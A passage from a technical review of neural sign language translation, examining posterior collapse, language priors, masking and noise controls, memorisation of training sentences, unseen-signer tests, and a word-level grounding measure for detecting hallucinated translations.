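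These translation models left that stage quickly. The English–Russian Transformer already had a good BLEU score after 20,000 steps, a quarter of its training. But it had millions of examples, and it translated from written text, which is much easier to convert into useful vectors than video. The result shows an order of learning, but it doesn't guarantee that every model will complete it.

### Posterior collapse in text autoencoders

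Decoders that never start to use their input have been studied most closely in text autoencoders. An autoencoder converts a sentence into a vector, called the code, and then reconstructs the sentence from it. The input contains every word of the required output, so missing information in the input cannot explain a failure to use it.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, worked with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes for each sentence. The decoder receives one code drawn at random from this distribution. Training minimises

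−log p(y | z) + D(q(z | y)‖p(z))

where y is the sentence, z is the code, q(z | y) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a fixed distribution that is the same for every sentence. (Strictly, the first term is an average over possible codes.) The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a penalty for making the code depend on the sentence. If the encoder gives every sentence the same distribution p(z), the penalty is zero, but the code contains no information.

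Almost every ordinary training run ended in this state, now called posterior collapse. The decoder predicted each word from the preceding ones, as a plain language model would. Bowman and colleagues explain that training at first improves the decoder because it is easier to optimise. Once the decoder ignores the code, almost no gradient reaches the encoder, so it cannot become useful.

They tried two remedies. One set the penalty's weight to zero at the start of training and raised it gradually. The other, word dropout, replaced some of the preceding words that the decoder received with a placeholder, which made the code more useful to the decoder. At the extreme, the decoder received no preceding words. The table gives the average loss per sentence on a standard collection of English text, in natural-logarithm units. The autoencoder figures are upper limits on its true loss.

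| | Plain language model | Autoencoder, total | Penalty included in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder receives the preceding words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Decoder receives no preceding words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

Access to the preceding words lowered the plain model's loss by 35 units. When the decoder had those words, the code reduced the reconstruction loss by only one unit, to 99, and added a penalty of two. Without them, the code reduced the reconstruction loss by 25 units and added a penalty of 15. Removing the preceding words therefore took the same kind of code from nearly useless to clearly useful.

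The comparison with translation is imperfect because an ordinary translation model's loss doesn't penalize using the source. In the first row of the table, ignoring the code was slightly better than using it, even by the training objective. This can't happen with a video that contains real information about its translation. If the penalty fully explained posterior collapse, the collapse would have little to do with sign language translation.

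Later work makes this unlikely. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) cites a result by Lucas and colleagues (2019) that collapsed solutions can arise even when training optimises the exact likelihood of the data. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) traced the failure to the encoder learning more slowly than the decoder. They trained an autoencoder whose code was a single number, so that they could plot its development. Early in training, the decoder began to associate different codes with different sentences. The encoder still gave almost the same distribution to every sentence, so these associations were of no use, and the decoder gradually lost them.

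He and colleagues fixed this by changing only the training schedule. They updated the encoder repeatedly before each update of the decoder, and usually returned to ordinary training within five epochs. The model no longer collapsed, and it predicted unseen text from two collections of online writing better than strong language models did. Because the network and the objective were unchanged, this better solution, which used the code, had been available all along, but ordinary training had failed to find it.

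There is also some evidence that making the preceding words less reliable leads a translation model to rely more on the source, as it led the autoencoder to rely more on its code. Voita and colleagues trained a translation model while replacing 10% of the words in the correct prefixes with random ones, a variant of word dropout. The model relied more on the source than one trained normally. Replacing words in the source sentences instead did not have this effect, and the resulting model relied less on the source when it had to continue from an unrelated prefix.

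### What beam search returns when the input is uninformative

If the encoder's vectors contain nothing useful about the text, beam search returns roughly the most probable sentence under the language prior, even if that sentence is rare. In the artificial corpus, each of the 256 possible sentences has a probability of 1/256. If one of them were slightly more frequent, at 1/200, an exact search would return it for every video and be wrong 199 times out of 200.

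Outputs can also be ungrounded when the model has extracted some information from the input. Suppose the sentence so far is "in this clip i'm going to show you how to", and the choice is between continuing with a salad or a bowline. By Bayes' rule,

p(bowline | x) / p(salad | x) = [p(bowline) / p(salad)] · [p(x | bowline) / p(x | salad)]

If salads make up 10% of the topics and bowlines 1%, the ratio of bowlines to salads is 1/10. A blurred view of the signer's hands might make the video four times as likely under "bowline" as under "salad". Multiplying the two gives 0.4, so salad is still the more probable topic. The video has changed the probabilities considerably, but the output would change only if the evidence exceeded ten to one. Rare subjects therefore need much clearer evidence than common ones, and the errors tend towards whatever was frequent in training.

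Each word the decoder produces also changes the prior for the next word. Once it has written "make" instead of "tie", "salad" has a higher prior, which even a clear sign for "knot" has to outweigh.

Voita and colleagues' measurements partly fit this account. In their English–French model, the source's share of influence declined as the translation grew longer. When they gave the model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position, even when that beginning was only one token long. So a single wrong word can be enough to make a model rely more on its own text.

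However, the model's own words did not generally weaken its use of the source. The source's share was higher when the model continued from its own translations than from human ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that machine translations are easier to continue because they have simpler syntax, fewer rare words and a word order closer to the source. The model's own words therefore seem to be a danger only when they don't fit the source, which is when exposure bias matters most.

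Beam search also makes the output more conventional when translation works well, so a bland sentence doesn't prove that the model ignored its input. Voita and colleagues scored their systems' outputs with simple language models based on counts of word sequences. Even at the end of training, the outputs were more predictable than the human references.

### If using the input lowers the loss, why does training fail?

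The training objective rewards using the input, which is a serious objection to the claim that training teaches only the language. Conditional entropy is never greater than entropy, so a model that uses an informative input correctly has a lower expected loss than any model that ignores it. With perfect optimisation and unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model would learn to use the input.

The argument assumes that the model has the true probabilities, which a model trained on a limited number of examples does not. Suppose a model for the artificial corpus gives 90% probability to one topic and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 63. Its loss for the topic word is 0.15 bits when that topic is right and 9.3 bits when it is wrong. Giving all 64 topics equal probability yields a loss of 6 bits, and the model's average is lower than that only if it is right more than 36% of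 the time. A model that is right for a third of new videos is much more accurate than random guessing, which is right once in 64 times, but its loss is higher because it is overconfident.

Small datasets encourage this kind of overconfidence. Every training video is unique, so a large enough network can memorise which text belongs to which video from irrelevant details such as the signer's clothes or the length of the recording. The training loss then approaches zero, but the memorised associations are useless for new videos. Tarrés and colleagues saw substantial overfitting in their larger models. Stronger regularisation, which makes memorisation harder, raised the reduced BLEU of a network with six encoder and three decoder layers from 0.93 to 2.78 on the validation set. This was one of the largest gains in their search for better settings, although reduced BLEU does not directly measure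 use of the video.

Weak features set a different limit. The decoder receives vectors that the encoder computed from the video, and these cannot contain more information about the text than the video does. If the vectors fail to capture the shape of the hand, two signs that differ only in handshape give the decoder the same input, however many examples it trains on. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) supports a role for the encoder, reporting that ungrounded translations often occur together with a deficient encoder, particularly in the vectors that represent individual words, and with fragile attention between decoder and encoder.

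Optimisation can fail even when the features and data are good enough, as in the autoencoders that collapsed under one training schedule but not another. The information can also be present in a form that is hard to learn from.

These causes lead to different expectations about what would help:

| Main cause | More training pairs | A better encoder | A different training method, with the same data and encoder |
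|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Use of the input rises | Use rises, because each sign needs fewer examples | Regularisation helps up to a point |
| Features that lack the information | Use rises little, then levels off | Use rises | Little effect |
| Training settles on a solution without the input | May have little effect | Helps if the features are useful from the start | Use can rise sharply |

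The most direct evidence concerns the amount of training data. Voita and colleagues trained the same type of translation model on random subsets of one dataset, from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. Models trained on more data generally relied more on the source throughout the sentence, and their attributions were concentrated on fewer source words. This is consistent with small datasets being the main reason models neglect the input, at least for written text. It doesn't show what would happen with video, where the features may reach their limit long before 30 million examples.

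Pose-based models improve on How2Sign after pretraining on a much larger collection of signing, but this improvement is harder to interpret. Pretraining adds examples, improves the encoder and changes the starting point for training, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. Separating them would require varying the amount of data and the quality of the encoder, and measuring how much the model uses the video in every combination.

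The prediction is less clear when the decoder is a large pretrained language model, because it has already gone through the early stages of learning language. In the artificial corpus, its loss would fall to about 8 bits almost immediately, as soon as it adapted to the four openings and the 64 topics, and any further improvement would have to come from the video. Training could therefore start improving the encoder sooner. But the encoder would still begin with weak and unstable features, and a decoder with a strong prior needs more evidence to change its output. With only a few thousand videos, memorising them may also be easier than learning to recognise the signs.

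## Sign language translators tested with the signer's hands and face hidden

A sign language translator that depends on the signing should do much worse when the signer's hands and face are hidden. Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested this on six systems. The scores fell, but three systems kept about four fifths of their BLEU score on German weather forecasts with the hands hidden. The team concluded that a higher BLEU score is not in itself evidence that a system understands signing better.

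### The corruption experiment

The experiment used two datasets. Phoenix-2014T, the collection of German weather forecasts, has 8,257 videos of nine interpreters, with 642 videos in the test set. CSL-Daily has 20,654 videos in which ten people use Chinese Sign Language to talk about everyday matters such as family, shopping and medical care. The weather forecasts are very repetitive, and more than 99% of the words in their test texts also appear in the training texts.

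The five gloss-free systems are GFSLT-VLP, SignCL, FLa-LLM, CiCo and C2RL. Ranum and colleagues took trained copies of these from the common codebase of *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation*. The sixth system, SingleStream, also learned from glosses. On Phoenix-2014T, the six scored between 21.1 and 23.6 BLEU. Their published scores, which exist for all but CiCo, range from 21.4 to 27.6, so much of the apparent difference disappeared when all six were tested the same way.

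The team then damaged the test videos. They used a segmentation program to trace the hands and face in every frame, then blanked out either or both. In another condition, they shuffled the frames of each video. For the noise condition, they ran the video through the gloss-free systems' encoders and replaced every number in the resulting vectors with a random one, keeping the mean and standard deviation. They had no access to SingleStream at that stage, so they replaced its pixels with random values instead.

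| Input | BLEU on Phoenix-2014T |
|---|---|
| Full video | 21.1 to 23.6 points |
| Both hands masked | 80 to 83% of the full score for GFSLT-VLP, CiCo and SignCL |
| Face masked | 53 to 68% of the full score for all six systems |
| Hands and face masked | 7.3 points on average for the five gloss-free systems |
| Noise | at most 1.2 points for every system |

The systems also scored several times as high on shuffled frames as on noise. On CSL-Daily, they kept 63 to 86% of their scores when the face was hidden, and again none scored above 1.2 points on noise.

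Ranum and colleagues point out that 7.3 points is almost three times the 2.5 points that separate the six systems. They therefore argue that what a system scores "while reading none of the signing" is larger than the differences researchers use to rank systems.

This argument compares a score with a difference between scores. If every system could earn the same 7.3 points without the signing, those points would cancel out in any comparison, and a lead of two points would have to come from something else. The points affect rankings only if some systems earn more of them than others, which seems to be the case. The masked scores vary by 0.9 around their average, apparently a standard deviation, and the full scores of the same five systems have a standard deviation of about 1. A lead on Phoenix-2014T could therefore come from points that systems still earn when the signer's hands and face are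 hidden. Confirming this would require checking whether the same systems lead in both conditions.

Sampling error is a simpler reason to distrust the ranking. With only 642 test sentences, each system's score has a 95% margin of error of more than two points. But on CSL-Daily, the full scores range from 7.0 to 28.2, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

### What the masks left visible

The phrase "none of the signing" is accurate only for the noise condition. The masks covered the hands and face but left the arms, shoulders and torso visible, along with posture and the timing of every movement. Signs differ in handshape, position and movement. A masked hand leaves a blank patch that moves with it, so its position and movement are still visible.

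Ranum and colleagues note in their appendix that the masks follow the outline of the hand, so the handshape may remain recognisable. When they repeated the experiment with a filled rectangle over each hand, the systems lost roughly ten further percentage points of their full scores, so the outlines had probably been helping. Even a rectangle shows where a hand is, how fast it moves and whether it approaches the other hand.

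The gloss-free systems averaged 7.3 points with masked videos and at most 1.2 with noise. The decoders and their language priors were the same in both conditions, so at least six of the 7.3 points seem to depend on something in the masked videos.

The noise may also have disrupted the decoders in a way that an uninformative video would not. Random numbers do not resemble the vectors that an encoder produces for any real video, so a decoder may produce unusually poor output from them. Giving each system the masked video of a different sentence would separate the two explanations. If the score stayed near seven, the systems would be relying on patterns learned from weather forecasts. If it fell to the noise level, they must have been using information from the arms and outlines. Ranum and colleagues report no such test.

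Masking can also exaggerate how much a system relies on what the mask hides. The systems were not trained on masked videos, so part of the loss may come from how different these videos look from the training videos. A system trained on masked videos might keep more than 7.3 points.

The systems may have scored well without the hands by reading the signers' lips rather than by guessing. Signers often silently form words of the spoken language with their lips, which linguists call mouthing. The signers in Phoenix-2014T are interpreters working from spoken German, so their lips may reveal many of the words in the reference. A system that reads them is using the signing, even if it makes little use of the hands. This would fit the finding that hiding the face lowered the scores of GFSLT-VLP, CiCo and SignCL more than hiding the hands did.

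Ranum and colleagues instead suspect the narrow subject matter of the forecasts. With the hands hidden, the systems kept 4 to 16% of their question-answering score on CSL-Daily, compared with 64 to 80% on Phoenix-2014T, so systems of the same design can depend heavily on the hands. But the two datasets differ in subject matter and signers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the systems were guessing or lip-reading on Phoenix-2014T. Covering only the mouth would test this better.

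### Which words earn the BLEU score

Ranum and colleagues also divided the BLEU score between content words, such as nouns and verbs, and function words, such as prepositions, articles and conjunctions. For each word sequence that an output shares with its reference, they split one unit of credit equally among the words in the sequence.

If both texts contain "rain in the north", they share four single words, three pairs, two sequences of three words and one of four. Each match counts as one unit of credit, split equally among its words, for a total of ten units. "Rain" and "north" each receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1 units. "In" and "the" each receive 1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + 1/4, or about 2.9 units, because they appear in more of the pairs and three-word sequences. The two function words account for 58% of the credit.

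By this method, function words accounted for 37% of the BLEU score, averaged over the six systems. On Phoenix-2014T, this amounts to about eight points. Ranum and colleagues count pronouns as content words because a signer has to point to the person or thing meant. Counting pronouns as function words raises the share to 42% on Phoenix-2014T and 50% on CSL-Daily.

Function words are also common. They make up about 33% of the words in the Phoenix-2014T test references, so their 37% of the credit is only slightly more than their share of the text. In CSL-Daily, they make up about 18% of the words and get roughly twice that share of the credit.

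The main concern is that signing contains few direct counterparts of these words. The Phoenix-2014T test texts contain 1,155 prepositions and similar words, while the glosses contain 57. The Chinese texts contain 1,279 particles, compared with 33 in the glosses, although that count covers only about half of the glosses. However, a gloss records only part of what a signer expresses, so a word missing from the glosses may still have a basis in the video. For example, the path of a hand can show rain moving from the coast towards the mountains, which a German translation needs prepositions to express.

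The noise condition shows more directly which words the systems can guess. Ranum and colleagues measured recall separately for each kind of word. With noise as input, recall of function words stayed at 69% of its normal level on Phoenix-2014T and 78% on CSL-Daily, while recall of content words fell to between 7 and 16%. Function words are particularly easy to guess in the German texts because the ten most common ones account for 76% of function-word occurrences, whereas the ten most common content words account for only 19% of content-word occurrences.

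Under noise, the systems kept at most 1.2 BLEU points in total, so guessing the function words does not earn the eight points that the method assigns to them. The longer sequences that BLEU counts usually include content words, so "in the" earns little if "north" is wrong. The 37% describes how the credit divides after a successful match, not how much a system can earn without the input.

A strong language prior can still raise the score of a system that uses the video. Once the system has recognised the signs for rain and north, the prior can supply "in the" between them. This turns two isolated matches into a four-word match without further information from the signing.

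### Test sentences that resemble training sentences

A system can also score well because it has already learned the test sentences, or similar ones, in training. In *Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation*, Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each test reference resembles the most similar training sentence. Their measure compares the characters of the two sentences and gives 100 for an exact copy. For example, two forecasts of a light to moderate wind that differ only in their word for "sea" score 91.4. The average was 78.2 for Phoenix-2014T and 46.7 for CSL-Daily, though scores are not strictly comparable between languages. About 5% of the Phoenix-2014T test references are exact copies of training sentences.

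Alkain and colleagues then divided the test sentences into quarters by similarity and computed a BLEU score for each quarter. They tested GFSLT-VLP and TwoStream-SLT, a gloss-based system that uses video and body poses.

| Similarity to training texts | GFSLT-VLP, Phoenix-2014T | TwoStream-SLT, Phoenix-2014T | GFSLT-VLP, CSL-Daily | TwoStream-SLT, CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 4.6 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 15.3 |
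| Second quarter | 12.2 | 20.5 | 7.4 | 23.0 |
| Third quarter | 19.1 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 31.0 |
| Highest quarter | 56.0 | 62.5 | 22.2 | 38.9 |

GFSLT-VLP's overall score of 20.27 on Phoenix-2014T does not represent its performance on either familiar or unfamiliar sentences. Ranum and colleagues found the same pattern with their six systems. For the tenth of the test sentences that least resembled the training texts, BLEU was only 12% of its value for the whole test set on Phoenix-2014T, and 32% on CSL-Daily.

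These differences do not prove that the systems ignored the video for familiar sentences. Greetings are short and have fixed wording, so even a careful translator would match the reference more often for a greeting than for an unusual forecast. The system also needs the video to determine when to output a greeting.

The outputs are better evidence of memorisation. 16% of GFSLT-VLP's translations were exact copies of training sentences. Only about 5% of the reference translations also appeared in the training data, so at least 11% of the system's translations were training sentences that differed from the reference. Some of these may have been acceptable paraphrases. On LSE-Health, a small dataset of health information in Spanish Sign Language, more than a quarter of the outputs were copies and the BLEU score was 4.3. Alkain and colleagues describe the system as copying almost random training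 sentences on this dataset.

Familiar sentences may also explain much of the score that remained after masking. With the full video, GFSLT-VLP scored 4.6 on the least familiar quarter of Phoenix-2014T, below the 7.3 points that the masked gloss-free systems averaged over the whole test set. If masked systems translate unfamiliar sentences no better than GFSLT-VLP does with the full video, few of those 7.3 points can have come from such sentences. Ranum and colleagues do not break down the masked scores by familiarity, which would show whether this explanation is right.

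### Signers who do not appear in the training data

The standard test set of Phoenix-2014T contains the same nine interpreters as the training set. A system can therefore adapt to their individual styles without learning to recognise signs from anyone else. Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, trained three gloss-free systems nine times each. Each time, they excluded two interpreters from the training data and used one for testing and the other for validation.

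| | Standard split | Average over nine unseen signers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 | 3.59 and 17.30 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 | 7.94 and 13.38 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 | 2.58 and 5.43 |

The paper's abstract reports that GFSLT-VLP's score fell from 21.44 to 3.59, but 3.59 is its worst result for a single signer. On average, it kept about half of its standard score. The worst result may also reflect a training run that went badly, because GASLT scored 10.07 on the same signer, close to its own average, and the training set was almost as large as the standard one. For some other signers, the training sets were up to 28% smaller, so not all of the general decline is due to the change of signer.

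The outputs resemble those of a decoder that no longer depends on its input. For the signer with the lowest score, GFSLT-VLP often produced the German for "and now the weather forecast for tomorrow", followed by the same date in November. For another signer, SignCL produced an announcement of the forecast for Saturday 29 November in response to nearly every video. Both systems had learned the language of the forecasts, but the information their encoders extracted from an unfamiliar signer was apparently too weak to guide the decoder.

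The same experiment on CSL-Daily had almost the opposite result. SignCL scored between 35.3 and 68.7 on the four unseen signers for whom Artiaga and colleagues completed its training, far above its published score of 16.2 on the standard split. Several people sign each sentence in CSL-Daily, so even with the videos divided by signer, at least 98% of the distinct test sentences for these four signers also occurred in training.

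A system must use the video to some extent to score this high, because it has to recognise which of thousands of known sentences a new person is signing. GASLT averaged only 3.63 over all ten signers despite the repeated sentences. But recognising a known sentence is easier than translating a new one, so a test of translation needs both new signers and new sentences.

### Scores near one BLEU point

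Very low scores make it harder to tell whether a system uses the video at all. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) held a competition on Swiss German Sign Language in 2022 and another in 2023, both mainly with television news. Microsoft won the first, scoring 0.6 BLEU. *Tackling Low-Resourced Sign Language Translation* (Tarres et al., 2022) describes an entry that scored 0.50, which was 0.38 points above the organisers' baseline. Tarres et al. warned that such poor results made their findings unreliable.

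The best entry in 2023 is described in *TTIC's Submission to WMT-SLT 23* (Sandoval-Castañeda, Li and colleagues, 2023). It scored 1.1 BLEU and received the highest rating from human judges, but the team called its translation quality "extremely low". Changing only how words were chosen from the model's probabilities varied the score between 0.8 and 1.1.

These scores are close to those of systems that received no useful input. Noise gave up to 1.2 points on Phoenix-2014T, and the pose-based How2Sign model that ignored its videos scored 0.8. However, those no-input scores come from weather forecasts and instructional videos and do not apply to the news, so they do not show that the competition entries were guessing too. News covers more subjects in more varied language, so a fluent guess should match fewer word sequences. Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues report no control that would give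 the no-input score for their data.

Their comparison of video encoders provides indirect evidence that the system used the signing. They changed only the encoder and kept the language model and translation data the same. On the validation set, the system scored 0.59 and 0.79 with two versions of I3D, the network used in the How2Sign baseline, and 1.82 with a newer network trained on American Sign Language videos. Training runs vary by chance, but a difference this large suggests that some of the score came from the video.

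No-input scores for one type of system can differ greatly between datasets. Under noise, SingleStream kept 4.0% of its score on Phoenix-2014T and 0.4% on CSL-Daily, or about 0.9 and 0.1 points. Phoenix-2014T contains weather forecasts, which are much easier to guess. Other scores also depend on the dataset. *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation* lists a highest published BLEU of 26.75 on Phoenix-2014T, but only 1.08 on MeineDGS, a collection of conversations in the same sign language.

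The result also depends on how researchers remove the information. SignCL scored 2.58 on the signer for whom it produced the same forecast almost every time, which is more than twice the highest noise score on Phoenix-2014T. The two figures come from different test videos and scoring programs, but they suggest that noise can underestimate the score a system can get with one well-chosen stock sentence. A score of 1.1 could be ten times the no-input score on one dataset and below it on another, so the input control has to use the same test set and scoring program as the result it accompanies, and preferably more than one kind of uninformative input.

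## Measuring, word by word, whether a sign language translator uses the video

An input control gives one score for a whole test set, so it cannot show which words in a translation came from the signing. In *Grounding or Guessing?*, Hamidullah and colleagues make a similar comparison for each word, measuring how much its probability depends on the correct video. They combine several such measurements into a reliability score and use it to predict which translations contain hallucinations.

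### Three passes through the decoder

The method runs the decoder three times with the same preceding words. One pass uses the true video, another switches off the decoder's attention to the video, and the third uses the video of a different sentence. Nothing else changes, so any difference in the next word's probability must come from the video.

Let p_vid be the probability of the chosen word with the true video, p₀ its probability with no video and p_mis its probability with the other sentence's video. The log-probability margin is

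log p_vid − log max(p₀, p_mis)

A margin near zero means that the word was almost as likely without the correct video. Using the larger of the two comparison probabilities makes the test stricter, because a word counts as a guess if it is nearly as likely in either comparison condition as it is with the correct video.

Suppose a model correctly produces "in this clip i'm going to show you how to tie a bowline", with these probabilities for two of its words:

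| | True video | No video | Another video | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to" after "going" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | log(0.99/0.98) = 0.01 |
| "bowline" after "tie a" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | log(0.40/0.02) = 3.00 |

The model assigns a much higher probability to "to" than to "bowline", but it would have written "to" even without the correct video. The correct video makes "bowline" twenty times as likely as the better of the two alternatives does. Ranking the words by confidence alone would therefore wrongly treat "to" as the stronger evidence of video use.

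Both comparisons have weaknesses. A missing video, like noise, may disrupt the decoder and make p₀ unusually low, so that a guess looks grounded. Using another sentence's video guards against this, but that video may share content with the true one. In a collection of weather forecasts, the signer in a randomly chosen video often mentions rain too, so "rain" can have a small margin even when the model recognised it correctly.

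A large margin doesn't show that a word is right either. If the model misreads a sign and writes "necktie", the video may have raised that word's probability from 0.02 to 0.5. The margin measures how much the video influenced the word, so it distinguishes guesses from misread signs.

### From word scores to a sentence score

Hamidullah and colleagues add several variants of the margin, including plain differences between the probabilities, and two measurements from inside the decoder. Hidden-state sensitivity compares the decoder's internal vector h for a word with the vector h₀ that it computes without the video:

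s = (1/π) · arccos( h·h₀ / (|h| |h₀|) )

The result is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. A small value means that removing the video hardly changed the decoder's state.

The other internal measurement is the attention weight on the video positions, averaged over all layers and attention heads, minus the same average for a blank input. It may add little in a standard Transformer, where the weights over all input positions sum to one for every word. The total weight on the video positions can then vary only if some input positions hold something else, such as a text prompt.

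Each token's reliability is a weighted sum of these measurements, passed through a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. To score a sentence, the team mainly averages the least reliable tenth of its tokens, rounded up (two tokens in a thirteen-token sentence), because one invented word can spoil a translation and an average over all the tokens might hide it.

However, the least reliable token is often a function word. In an example from the conference slides by Hamidullah and colleagues, a model produced "I am hoping you are the same" where the reference was "I think the same about you". The two pieces of the invented word "hoping" have reliabilities of 0.24 and 0.26, but "am" is lower, at 0.21. The output has eight tokens, so the least reliable tenth is a single token, and the score would depend on "am" alone.

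The published comparison does not clearly favour pooling the lowest tenth over taking the plain average. The lowest tenth had the stronger linear correlation with the hallucination rate in three of the four combinations of system and dataset, but the plain average had the stronger rank correlation in three of the four.

### How the labels define a hallucination

The weights in the reliability score come from training on labelled outputs, so the labels determine what the score learns to predict. Hamidullah and colleagues adapted CHAIR, a measure originally designed to find invented objects in image captions. Their version is

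CHAIR = unmatched content words in the output / all content words in the output

The calculation, which doesn't use the video, counts a content word as unmatched if it is missing from the reference or occurs more often in the output than in the reference. For German, the program keeps nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, removes stop words and reduces the rest to their base forms.

This CHAIR score is close to one minus p₁, the single-word precision in BLEU, restricted to content words. As the team added more noise to the video features from CSL-Daily, CHAIR rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while one minus single-word BLEU rose from 0.53 to 0.69. On Phoenix-2014T, the two stayed within about 0.05 of each other as the team removed up to 40% of the frames. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns to predict low word overlap, so it has the same problems with different wording as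 overlap scores do.

Two of the printed translations show how this can affect a label. In one, the reference has a fresh wind in the "bergland" (mountainous country), and the output has it "auf den bergen" (on the mountains). The team judges this translation semantically correct, but its CHAIR is above zero because "bergen" doesn't match "bergland". In the other, the output gives the wind's strength but omits that it comes from the south-east. Its CHAIR is zero because all its content words appear in the reference.

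For the detection task, any value above zero counts as a hallucination, so a single synonym is enough. This threshold is very low, since about half of the content words are unmatched on average even with undamaged CSL-Daily videos. The task is therefore closer to separating near-perfect matches from all other translations than to finding translations unrelated to the signing.

### Detection results

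The experiment tested SpaMo, a gloss-free system, and TwoStream-SLT, a gloss-based one, on both datasets. SpaMo feeds features of the signer's appearance and motion to a language model. The experiment also compared the grounding measure with three measures that use only the probabilities from the normal pass. Confidence is the probability of the chosen word, perplexity is one divided by that probability, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary.

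The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a detector assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive output than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| | CSL-Daily, gloss-based | CSL-Daily, gloss-free | Phoenix-2014T, gloss-based | Phoenix-2014T, gloss-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.803 | 0.951 | 0.827 | 0.918 |
| Confidence | 0.647 | 0.953 | 0.618 | 0.926 |
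| Perplexity | 0.609 | 0.952 | 0.595 | 0.888 |
| Entropy | 0.729 | 0.958 | 0.639 | 0.871 |
| All combined | 0.865 | 0.963 | 0.899 | 0.940 |

In the gloss-free system, the grounding measure alone scores about the same as plain confidence (0.951 against 0.953 on CSL-Daily, and 0.918 against 0.926 on Phoenix-2014T). It clearly beats confidence only in the gloss-based system, by 0.156 and 0.209. Combining all the measures gives the best result in every case, but in the gloss-free system it adds only 0.005 and 0.014 to the best text-only measure.

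The slides describe a gain of 0.20 over entropy as consistent across all settings, but in the published results the difference ranges from a loss of 0.007 to a gain of 0.188. Another headline figure, a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual hallucination rates, comes from the gloss-free system on CSL-Daily, where entropy alone reached 0.75.

These results do not fit the team's explanation of why gloss-free systems hallucinate. Hamidullah and colleagues argue that such systems often write words with great confidence even though the video barely affects them, and that text-only measures miss these cases. If that were the main source of errors, confidence should be a poor warning sign in gloss-free systems. Instead, it is an excellent warning sign in those systems and a poor one in the gloss-based system. One possible reason is that an invented word makes a later word in the same sentence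 less certain, which would be enough for a confidence measure to flag the sentence.

The measures being compared also overlap, because the log-probability margin includes the model's confidence as one of its terms. The paper's main formula also lists the raw probability of the chosen word as an optional part of the grounding measure. Adding this probability produced a very strong predictor and reduced the weight of hidden-state sensitivity. Part of the measure's success may therefore come from ordinary confidence.

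### The share of positive examples

The grounding measure's average precision is between 0.954 and 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. Average precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. A detector that ranks outputs at random has an average precision equal to the share of positives, so a high value means little if nearly every output is positive.

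Hamidullah and colleagues do not report that share, but their figures allow an estimate. For the gloss-based system on CSL-Daily, perplexity had an AUC of only 0.609 but an average precision of 0.980. If the scores of positive and negative outputs are normally distributed with the same spread, these values imply that about 97% of the outputs were positive. The same calculation gives about 85% for the gloss-based system on Phoenix-2014T, and similar shares for the gloss-free system on each dataset.

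The headline accuracy of 97%, again from the gloss-free system on CSL-Daily, is therefore unimpressive, because flagging every translation would be right about as often. Accuracy also depends heavily on the detector's threshold. On CSL-Daily with the gloss-based system, combining all the measures improved the ranking but lowered accuracy from 96% to 75%, and confidence reached only 51%, far below what flagging everything would achieve. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the share of positives, so it is better for comparison. But there are so few negative outputs that differences as small as 0.002 or 0.008 don't show which measure is better.

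### Reliability when the video is damaged

A measure of video use should respond when the video becomes less useful. Hamidullah and colleagues report that reliability falls as they damage the input, but their own figures show little of this:

| Damage | | BLEU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the features, CSL-Daily | None | 17.84 | 0.41 |
| | Level 0.1 | 14.41 | 0.36 |
| | Level 0.4 | 7.51 | 0.36 |
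| Frames removed, Phoenix-2014T | 1% | 23.58 | 0.37 |
| | 10% | 23.49 | 0.44 |
| | 40% | 16.80 | 0.39 |

On CSL-Daily, BLEU fell by more than half while reliability dropped by 0.05, and the entire drop in reliability occurred at the lowest level of noise. On Phoenix-2014T, reliability was slightly higher with 40% of the frames missing than with 1%. The team attributes the fluctuations to the training objective, which rewards ranking translations by risk rather than producing calibrated values.

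Another possible reason is that a damaged video can still influence the decoder strongly while leading it to the wrong words, so use of the video may fall more slowly than translation quality. Plotting the margins and hidden-state angles separately would show whether this happened, because neither depends on weights learned from the CHAIR labels.

### Why glosses should tie the output to the video

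A gloss-based system trains its encoder to predict glosses, such as REGEN and NORD for a forecast of rain in the north. The encoder receives no preceding German words, so it has to find most of the evidence for the glosses in the video. Gloss prediction also trains the encoder directly, without going through the decoder, so the encoder keeps learning even if the decoder ignores its output. When the decoder learns to write German, it can start from vectors that already distinguish the signs.

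This measurement requires someone who knows the sign language to watch each video and label every sign with a gloss. Hamidullah and colleagues call this annotation costly and time-consuming, though they give no figure, and note that most large datasets have no glosses.

The measurements are consistent with the expected benefit of glosses. Hidden-state sensitivity was mostly between 0.20 and 0.35 in the gloss-free system and between 0.55 and 0.70 in the gloss-based one, which also had more words with large margins. But the two systems differ in much more than glosses. They use different language models, T5 and mBART, whose internal angles may not be comparable. The gloss-free system also splits words into smaller pieces, and the ending "ing" is easy to guess after "hop", whether or not the video supports "hoping". Many of its small margins could therefore come from how it divides words. Training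 the same system with and without glosses, with everything else unchanged, would isolate their effect.

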